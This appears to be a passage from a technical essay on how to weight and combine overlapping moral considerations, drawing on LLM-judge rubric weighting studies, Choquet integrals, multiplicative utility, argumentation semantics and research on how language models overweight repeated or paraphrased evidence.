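Shen and colleagues compared three sets of weights on the same kind of refined criteria. The table shows the percentage of resulting verdicts that matched the preferred answer. PPE is a set of about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Judge and test | Equal weights | Weights assigned by a model | Correlation-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
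| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 61.1 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 68.2 | 69.7 | 70.9 |

Correlation-based weights did best in all four rows. The JudgeBench results come from 350 pairs, so the 3.3-point gain is only about 12 pairs, and the lead over model-assigned weights is about three pairs. The gain on PPE is smaller but unlikely to be due to chance, because that test is much larger.

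Another version of the experiment is more relevant to overlap. The system keeps proposing new criteria until it has rejected a set number of them as redundant or misaligned. When the researchers raised that number from 15 to 20, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights and from 72.4% to 67.1% with model-assigned weights. With correlation-based weights, it hardly changed, at 73.1%. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to noise from correlated criteria, which they say their weights counteract. This explanation is plausible, but accuracy with equal weights had also varied by a point or more between the lower settings, without a clear trend.

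Models trained on the scores also did better with correlation-based weights than with equal weights. On BiGGen Bench, a test of open-ended answers, Qwen3-4B scored 82.8% with correlation-based weights and 81.3% with equal weights. Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.1% and 68.6%, respectively.

### Comparing importance in pairs

Yang and colleagues estimate importance, which correlation doesn't measure, by asking a model which of two criteria should carry more weight for a given question. They ask about every pair in both orders, since models can favour whichever item comes first. If the model picks the same criterion both times, that criterion should have α times the weight of the other, where α is a fixed number above 1. If the answers conflict, or the model calls the pair neutral, the two should have equal weight.

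The system arranges these ratios in a table and takes the weights from the table's principal eigenvector, the list of weights that best fits the ratios in one mathematical sense. The mathematician Thomas Saaty proposed this calculation in 1977 for the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular method in decision analysis. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, for example by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, the model compares all the pairs again with access to its earlier reasons. The system keeps the new answers only if they are more consistent.

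Yang and colleagues then compared weighting methods on six benchmarks. Every method used the same criteria and the same yes-or-no decisions about which answers met them, so only the weights differed. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights assigned directly by a model | Correlation-based weights | Pairwise importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
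| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

Correlation-based weights beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.7 points on average. This supports Shen and colleagues' findings, because a separate team obtained it with other criteria. Pairwise importance did even better, with an average gain of 2.6 points. The researchers chose α separately for each benchmark, which could exaggerate the method's benefit. However, on the four benchmarks where they varied α, every value they tried of 2 or more beat the correlation-based weights on average.

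A model that assigned all the weights at once hardly improved on equal weights, even though it was given the whole list. Comparing all the pairs in a single request instead of separately lowered accuracy on JudgeBench from 78.3% to 75.8%. Models of this kind evidently weigh a whole list poorly in one step. Separate comparisons take more requests, however, and a list of eight considerations needs 56 before any are reconsidered.

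Pairwise comparisons alone don't remove double counting. Suppose a list has emotional well-being and three exact copies of autonomy, and the model judges all four equally important. Each gets a quarter of the weight, so autonomy gets three quarters, even though every comparison is correct, because a copy of autonomy is as important as autonomy.

Even if the model ranks well-being above each copy of autonomy, autonomy may still get more weight overall. With three copies and α = 2, well-being gets 0.4 and each copy gets 0.2, so autonomy gets 0.6 in total. The two would have equal weight only at α = 3, or at α = 4 with four copies.

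Yang and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by instructing the model to treat a duplicate as less important than a specific, unique requirement. This lowers the weight of each copy, but α sets the size of the reduction regardless of how many copies there are. It is safer to group the considerations first, compare the groups' importance, and then divide each group's weight among its members.

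### Why correlations are a poor guide for moral lists

The correlation-based rule requires scores for the same items across many cases. With a rubric, these can come from many answers to one question, but a moral scorer writes a new list of considerations for each action. To estimate how autonomy and respect are correlated, it would have to score both for many other actions.

With few cases, correlation estimates are too rough to settle a close verdict. In the doctor's case, similarity weighting and the full inverse both give a total of zero when the correlation is 0.54 among the autonomy items and 0.3 between the supporting items. If 30 cases produce an estimate of 0.54, the true value could easily lie between 0.22 and 0.75, and the total between −0.44 and +0.16. With 1,000 cases, the range for the correlation narrows to 0.49–0.58.

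How much two considerations overlap also depends on which cases are compared. Honesty and safety are correlated when people sell used cars, but probably not when they fill in tax returns. A system would have to decide which actions are similar enough to the one it is judging, and it could not decide this from data alone.

Reweighting is also difficult because the theory concerns shared errors, while unlabelled data shows only shared scores. Suppose two criteria each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time and err independently. Their votes still have a correlation of 0.36, because both are usually right. A rule based on the raw correlation would reduce their weights as if they repeated each other.

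The idea of a shared error also assumes that scores are evidence for a verdict. If a contribution instead measures part of what makes an act wrong, a high correlation is no reason to reduce it. The used-car seller's case shows the mistake that applying the rule would then cause.

Suppose the seller lies about the brakes to get money needed for rent. The need counts 0.90 in favor of the sale, while dishonesty and danger to the buyer each count 0.55 against it. Both concerns are real, so the total is 0.90 − 1.10 = −0.20 and the sale is wrong. If the two concerns have a correlation of 0.8 across similar sales, the square-root rule cuts the case against the sale to 1.10/√1.8 = 0.82, and the total becomes +0.08. The full inverse cuts it to 1.10/1.8 = 0.61, for a total of +0.29. The sale becomes acceptable under both rules because most sellers who lie about their cars also endanger the buyer.

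## Replacing the sum when considerations interact

Reweighting gives each consideration one adjusted weight and then adds the scores as before. Other rules give weights to combinations of considerations, so autonomy can count in full when nothing else on the list overlaps with it, but add almost nothing when self-determination is already there.

### Weights for sets of considerations

A capacity assigns a weight to every set of considerations, including sets with only one member. The empty set has zero weight, and adding a consideration to a set never reduces its weight. Arcidiacono, in *Robustness Analysis for Interacting Criteria in Advanced Decision Support Systems*, calls criteria redundant when their joint weight is less than the sum of their separate weights, and synergic when it is more. Autonomy and self-determination are probably redundant. Telling a patient his diagnosis and making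 sure he understands it are synergic, since neither achieves much without the other.

The Choquet integral uses these weights to combine scores. It starts with the lowest score, which every consideration reaches, and multiplies it by the weight of the whole set. It then multiplies the step up to the next score by the weight of the considerations that reach that level, and continues to the top. With the scores in ascending order,

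C = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) × μ(Aᵢ)

where x₀ is zero, Aᵢ is the set of considerations that score at least xᵢ, and μ(Aᵢ) is its weight.

In the doctor's case, three items count against withholding the diagnosis. Autonomy and self-determination each have a strength of 0.72, which is 0.12 more than the third item's 0.60. The opposition is therefore 0.60 times the weight of all three together, plus 0.12 times the weight of autonomy and self-determination together.

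| Weight of one item | Weight of two | Weight of three | Opposition | Total, with support of 1.275 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | +0.555 | right |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.852 | +0.423 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.04 | −0.765 | wrong |

The first row uses only the strongest item, and the last row is the plain sum. A capacity can also give different pairs different weights. Suppose, as before, that autonomy covers all of self-determination and three quarters of respect. Then autonomy and self-determination have a combined weight of 1, all three have a combined weight of 1.25, and the opposition is 0.75 + 0.12 = 0.87, the same result as the partial overlap formula.

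Standard capacities fix the weight of the full set at 1, which keeps the result between the lowest and highest scores. That works for comparing options on a fixed list, but here it would turn each side's total into a kind of average. The table doesn't fix the full set's weight, and this avoids a fault of both the mean and similarity weighting, which is that adding a weak consideration can lower a side's total. If somebody adds "being consulted", the weak restatement of autonomy with a strength of 0.20, the opposition's total can't fall, because the larger set weighs at least as much as the smaller one.

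Synergistic considerations, unlike overlapping ones, weigh more together than the sum of their separate weights. Suppose telling the patient and making sure he understands each weigh 0.2 alone and 1 together. A doctor who scores 0.9 on telling and 0.3 on understanding gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42. A doctor who scores 0.6 on both gets 0.60. A sum with equal weights would rate the two doctors the same.

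### Support and opposition

The table changes only the opposing side. If emotional well-being and compassion also weigh 1.1 together, the support is 0.42 × 1.1 + 0.435 = 0.897, and the total falls from +0.423 to +0.045. Correcting only one side can decide the verdict, so using a Choquet integral requires the same care as merging.

Computing the sides separately also assumes that no supporting item changes the weight of an opposing one. The bipolar Choquet integral drops this assumption by weighting each combination of a supporting set with an opposing set. Arcidiacono uses it to extend PROMETHEE, a family of methods that rank options by comparing them in pairs. The bipolar integral needs a much larger table of weights, because each of the doctor's five considerations can be for, against or absent, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

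### The number of weights

Even the ordinary version needs 2ⁿ − 2 weights for *n* considerations, once the weight of the full set is fixed at 1. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) calls using the full model directly "hardly feasible" for this reason. The usual compromise lets considerations interact only in pairs. This requires (n² + n)/2 values according to *RIGA* (2023), or one fewer once the total is fixed at 1.

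| Considerations | Free weights, all sets | Free weights, pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 14 |
| 8 | 254 | 35 |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 209 |

*BACQ* (2024), a project to benchmark quantum computers, recommends the pairwise version as a good balance between simplicity and expressiveness. It also arranges the criteria in a tree, with a separate rule at each branch point. A tree would help with the doctor's list, because its five considerations make ten pairs, and only four of those are between considerations on the same side.

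For two overlapping items that each weigh 1, the pairwise rule reduces to

a + b − s × min(a, b)

where s runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for full overlap. This is the earlier formula, a + b − o, with the overlap set at a fixed share of the weaker item. For autonomy and respect, s is 0.75 and the overlap is 0.45.

With three or more items, the pairwise rule can't remove all the repetition. Three perfect copies, each of weight 1, form three pairs, and subtracting a full overlap for each pair would leave nothing. As before, what all three share has to be added back, but a pairwise model has no term for that. Since adding an item may not lower a set's weight, the overlaps can total at most 1.5, so three copies weigh at least 1.5. In general, *n* copies weigh at least *n*/2. In the doctor's case, the opposition can't go below 1.08 and the total can't rise above +0.195, whatever the pairwise weights.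 A system with a pairwise model should therefore merge exact duplicates before applying it.

### Finding the weights

Analysts rarely ask people for these weights directly, since people seem more confident making decisions than explaining them. Arcidiacono describes an indirect method in which the decision maker compares some familiar options and the analyst infers weights that would reproduce the comparisons.

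The indirect method needs the same criteria to recur. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (2025) describes a system that meets this condition. To decide whether one event in a text caused another, the system asks a language model to do six sub-tasks and combines the answers with a Choquet integral. The sub-tasks are the same for every text, so one set of weights can serve for all texts. A moral scorer that writes a new list of criteria for each action has no past decisions about that list from which to infer weights.

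A system could instead treat the weights as uncertain. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis tries many sets of weights that fit what the decision maker has said, and reports how often each result comes out. If the doctor's items may overlap but don't reinforce one another, the opposition lies between 0.72 and 2.04 and the support between 0.855 and 1.275. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two sides vary independently, withholding the diagnosis comes out right about 26% of the time. This figure shows that the scores alone don't settle the verdict, but it isn't the probability that the doctor is right, since nobody thinks all degrees of overlap are equally plausible.

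A quicker check works when there is no synergy. If the strongest single item on one side outweighs the plain sum of the other side, overlap cannot change the verdict.

### Multiplicative utility

The multiplicative utility model, another standard tool of decision analysis, handles interaction with one extra number, K. For two considerations with weighted scores a and b, the combined value is

a + b + Kab

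and for longer lists it satisfies 1 + KU = Π(1 + Kuᵢ), where the uᵢ are the weighted scores and U is their combined value. A negative K makes considerations partly replace each other, a positive K makes them reinforce each other, and at zero the model is the plain sum.

The model uses the same K for every pair, which keeps it simple but makes it a poor model of overlap. It can't treat autonomy as overlapping with self-determination but not with honesty. With K at −1, two copies of autonomy count 0.92 when they should count 0.72, the same as two separate reasons of that strength. In the doctor's case, the opposition to withholding becomes 1 − 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.40 = 0.969 and the support becomes 0.916, so the total is −0.053 and withholding is narrowly "wrong".

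Multiplying is also closer to adding than it looks. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that taking exponentials turns any additive value function into a product that ranks the options identically. Taking logarithms of the factors similarly turns the multiplicative utility model into a sum, as long as the factors are all positive. The model therefore can't represent the patient whose refusal of treatment reversed the ranking of the operation and the brace. It differs from a sum only when the sizes of the totals matter as well as their order, as when we subtract one side's total from the other's.

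### Similar arguments in formal argumentation

Researchers in formal argumentation represent a dispute as a network of arguments that attack or support one another. A "gradual semantics" is a rule that gives each argument a strength. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) reviews several such rules, including the h-categoriser, which sets an argument's strength to 1 / (1 + the sum of its attackers' strengths).

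Under that rule, each copy of an attack weakens the argument further. Leila Amgoud and colleagues addressed this problem in *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments* (2018). Their main principle is that similar attackers should weaken an argument less than equally strong attackers that have nothing in common.

Suppose three arguments, each with a strength of 1, attack the argument for withholding the diagnosis. The h-categoriser leaves that argument with a strength of 1/4. If all three attackers make the same point, they should count as one, which leaves it with 1/2. If two are identical and half of the third is new, they should count as 1.5 attackers, which leaves it with 0.4. The max-based semantics counts only the strongest attacker, so it also gives 1/2 for three copies. But it gives 1/2 for three unrelated objections as well, because it ignores two of them.

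Some frameworks include supporters as well as attackers, which makes them closer to a list of moral considerations. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) uses one of these frameworks to look for possible agreement between people in conflict, and compares two popular semantics for it. One of them, DF-QuAD, combines the arguments on each side by the multiplicative rule with K at −1, then moves the argument up or down from a starting strength. If withholding the diagnosis starts at 0.5, the doctor's list lowers it to 0.474. Adding one exact copy of emotional well-being raises it to 0.51. The bounded scale keeps the copy's effect small, but the copy still moves the argument from below its starting strength to above it.

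Adjusting for similarity would prevent this, but formal argumentation doesn't make the similarities any easier to find.

### The case for a corrected sum

The best reason to keep a sum is still that people can inspect it and dispute it. In the value tree, the case against the doctor consisted of 0.72 for control over the patient's remaining time and 0.15 for condescension. Someone who thinks condescension is worse than that can propose 0.30 and see at once that the total changes by 0.15.

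The result of a Choquet integral is harder to check and dispute. In the version with weights of 1, 1.1 and 1.2, the opposition was 0.852. Removing respect lowers it by 0.06, and removing either autonomy or self-determination lowers it by 0.072. These effects add up to only 0.204, so most of the opposition doesn't belong to any one item. Analysts can divide it using the Shapley value, which averages what an item adds over every order in which the items could enter the set. This gives 0.306 each to autonomy and self-determination and 0.24 to respect. The shares add up to 0.852, but they change whenever someone adds a related item to the list, and few patients or doctors could check them.

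Bouyssou and Pirlot similarly defend simple models on the ground that most people can't handle complicated ones. They also say that an analyst chooses the scores so that they can be added. This defence works only if the list of considerations meets the conditions for addition.

Some evidence suggests that the rule for combining scores matters less than the list of considerations. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept a rubric's criteria and the judgments on each criterion fixed, and changed only how the scores were weighted and combined. Neither a hierarchy nor the correlation-based weights of Shen and colleagues gave consistent gains. With one judge model the flat weighted list was the most accurate, and with another the correlation-based weights added only 0.27 percentage points. Earlier experiments had found much better results for those weights. However, the 2026 study concerns rubrics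 for grading answers, and it didn't test a Choquet integral or count duplicates.

*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) turns an existing rubric into an explicit graph of how the criteria combine, instead of leaving this to a fixed formula or to the judge's prompt. A moral scorer could similarly use a few plain rules, such as "count the stronger of autonomy and self-determination" or "ignore the benefit if the patient refused". A reader could dispute each rule separately, which isn't true of a table of 30 weights.

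### Asking for one judgment of the whole list

A system can avoid explicitly adding scores by giving a model the whole list of considerations and asking for a verdict. A good model might identify three items as one concern, competence as only a condition, or two reasons as strengthening each other, without a formula.

A single verdict doesn't show how much each consideration contributed, so a reader can't tell whether repetition influenced it. Asking the model afterwards is unreliable. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave Llama 3.1 70B sets of documents on controversial yes-or-no questions and asked which document's removal would change its answer most. It identified the correct document for only 26% of the questions.

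The same study directly measured the influence of repetition, using questions on 95 topics, including ethics and bioethics. Models read either distinct documents or paraphrases of a single document, all opposing their initial answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | Distinct documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 (a small version) | 63.7 | 75.6 |
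| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 |

Paraphrases persuaded all four models more than distinct documents did, although distinct documents worked better on Llama when there were only one or two. The effect was weaker when the model started with one document on each side, which is closer to the doctor's case. In that setup, Llama gave more weight to distinct documents, but some smaller models still responded more to the paraphrases.

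The way a list divides its text also affects how much weight the text gets. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four models the same 160 words of evidence either as one record or as four. Splitting one source's text into four records raised its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging four sources into one record lowered their influence by 9 to 32 points. A moral list with three bullet points for autonomy and one for well-being may similarly give autonomy more weight, even if the well-being bullet contains just as much.

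Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that repeated text matters more than the number of sources. The 13 open-weight models they tested usually trusted a government source over a social media user. Showing the user's claim twice reversed this preference, even without a new source. When the claim appeared once under two users' names, the models still preferred the government source. Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence them helped, but usually not enough. Fine-tuning one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79.2%.

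These experiments used fairly small or older models, and stronger ones do better when they have information about how the evidence overlaps. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two small judges ignored a note that several news reports came from one source, but Gemini 2.5 Pro took it into account. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* used simulated reports with an exact correct answer. In one condition, three agreeing reports from the same source were worth 1.70 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them that weight, but Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 2.64 and GPT-6 Luna 0.67.

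The prompt in that experiment stated exactly how the reports depended on one another. A list of moral considerations doesn't include that information, so the result shows that the best models can account for overlap when told about it, but not whether they can estimate it themselves. An instruction to "count each concern once" may not help, since it can also remove distinct concerns. Telling the two accurate models to use one report per source made their answers worse when the reports were independent.

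Judging the list as a whole also limits the effect of repetition, while summing scores does not. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* that, for a common type of language model under idealised conditions, the effect of repeating one assertion levels off. Some answers changed almost at once, and others never changed, however often the assertion appeared.

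The number of arguments can matter even when they aren't repeats. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models decide 15 hard appeal cases after reading arguments from both sides. The number of arguments predicted the outcome for 12 of 20 judge configurations. Ten of these favoured the side with more arguments, and two versions of Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side with fewer. When two research assistants counted the separate arguments in 50 submissions, their counts matched for only one submission, because one assistant divided the text more finely than the other. People counting moral considerations would probably disagree for the same reason.

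Planted duplicates can test a model that judges the whole list at once, just as they can test a sum. The tester would record the probability the model assigns to "wrong" instead of the total, and would shuffle the items because Naphade also found that earlier documents had more influence. Giving the model the value tree instead of the flat list should reduce the risk of double counting, because the tree has one entry for each concern, however many names that concern has.
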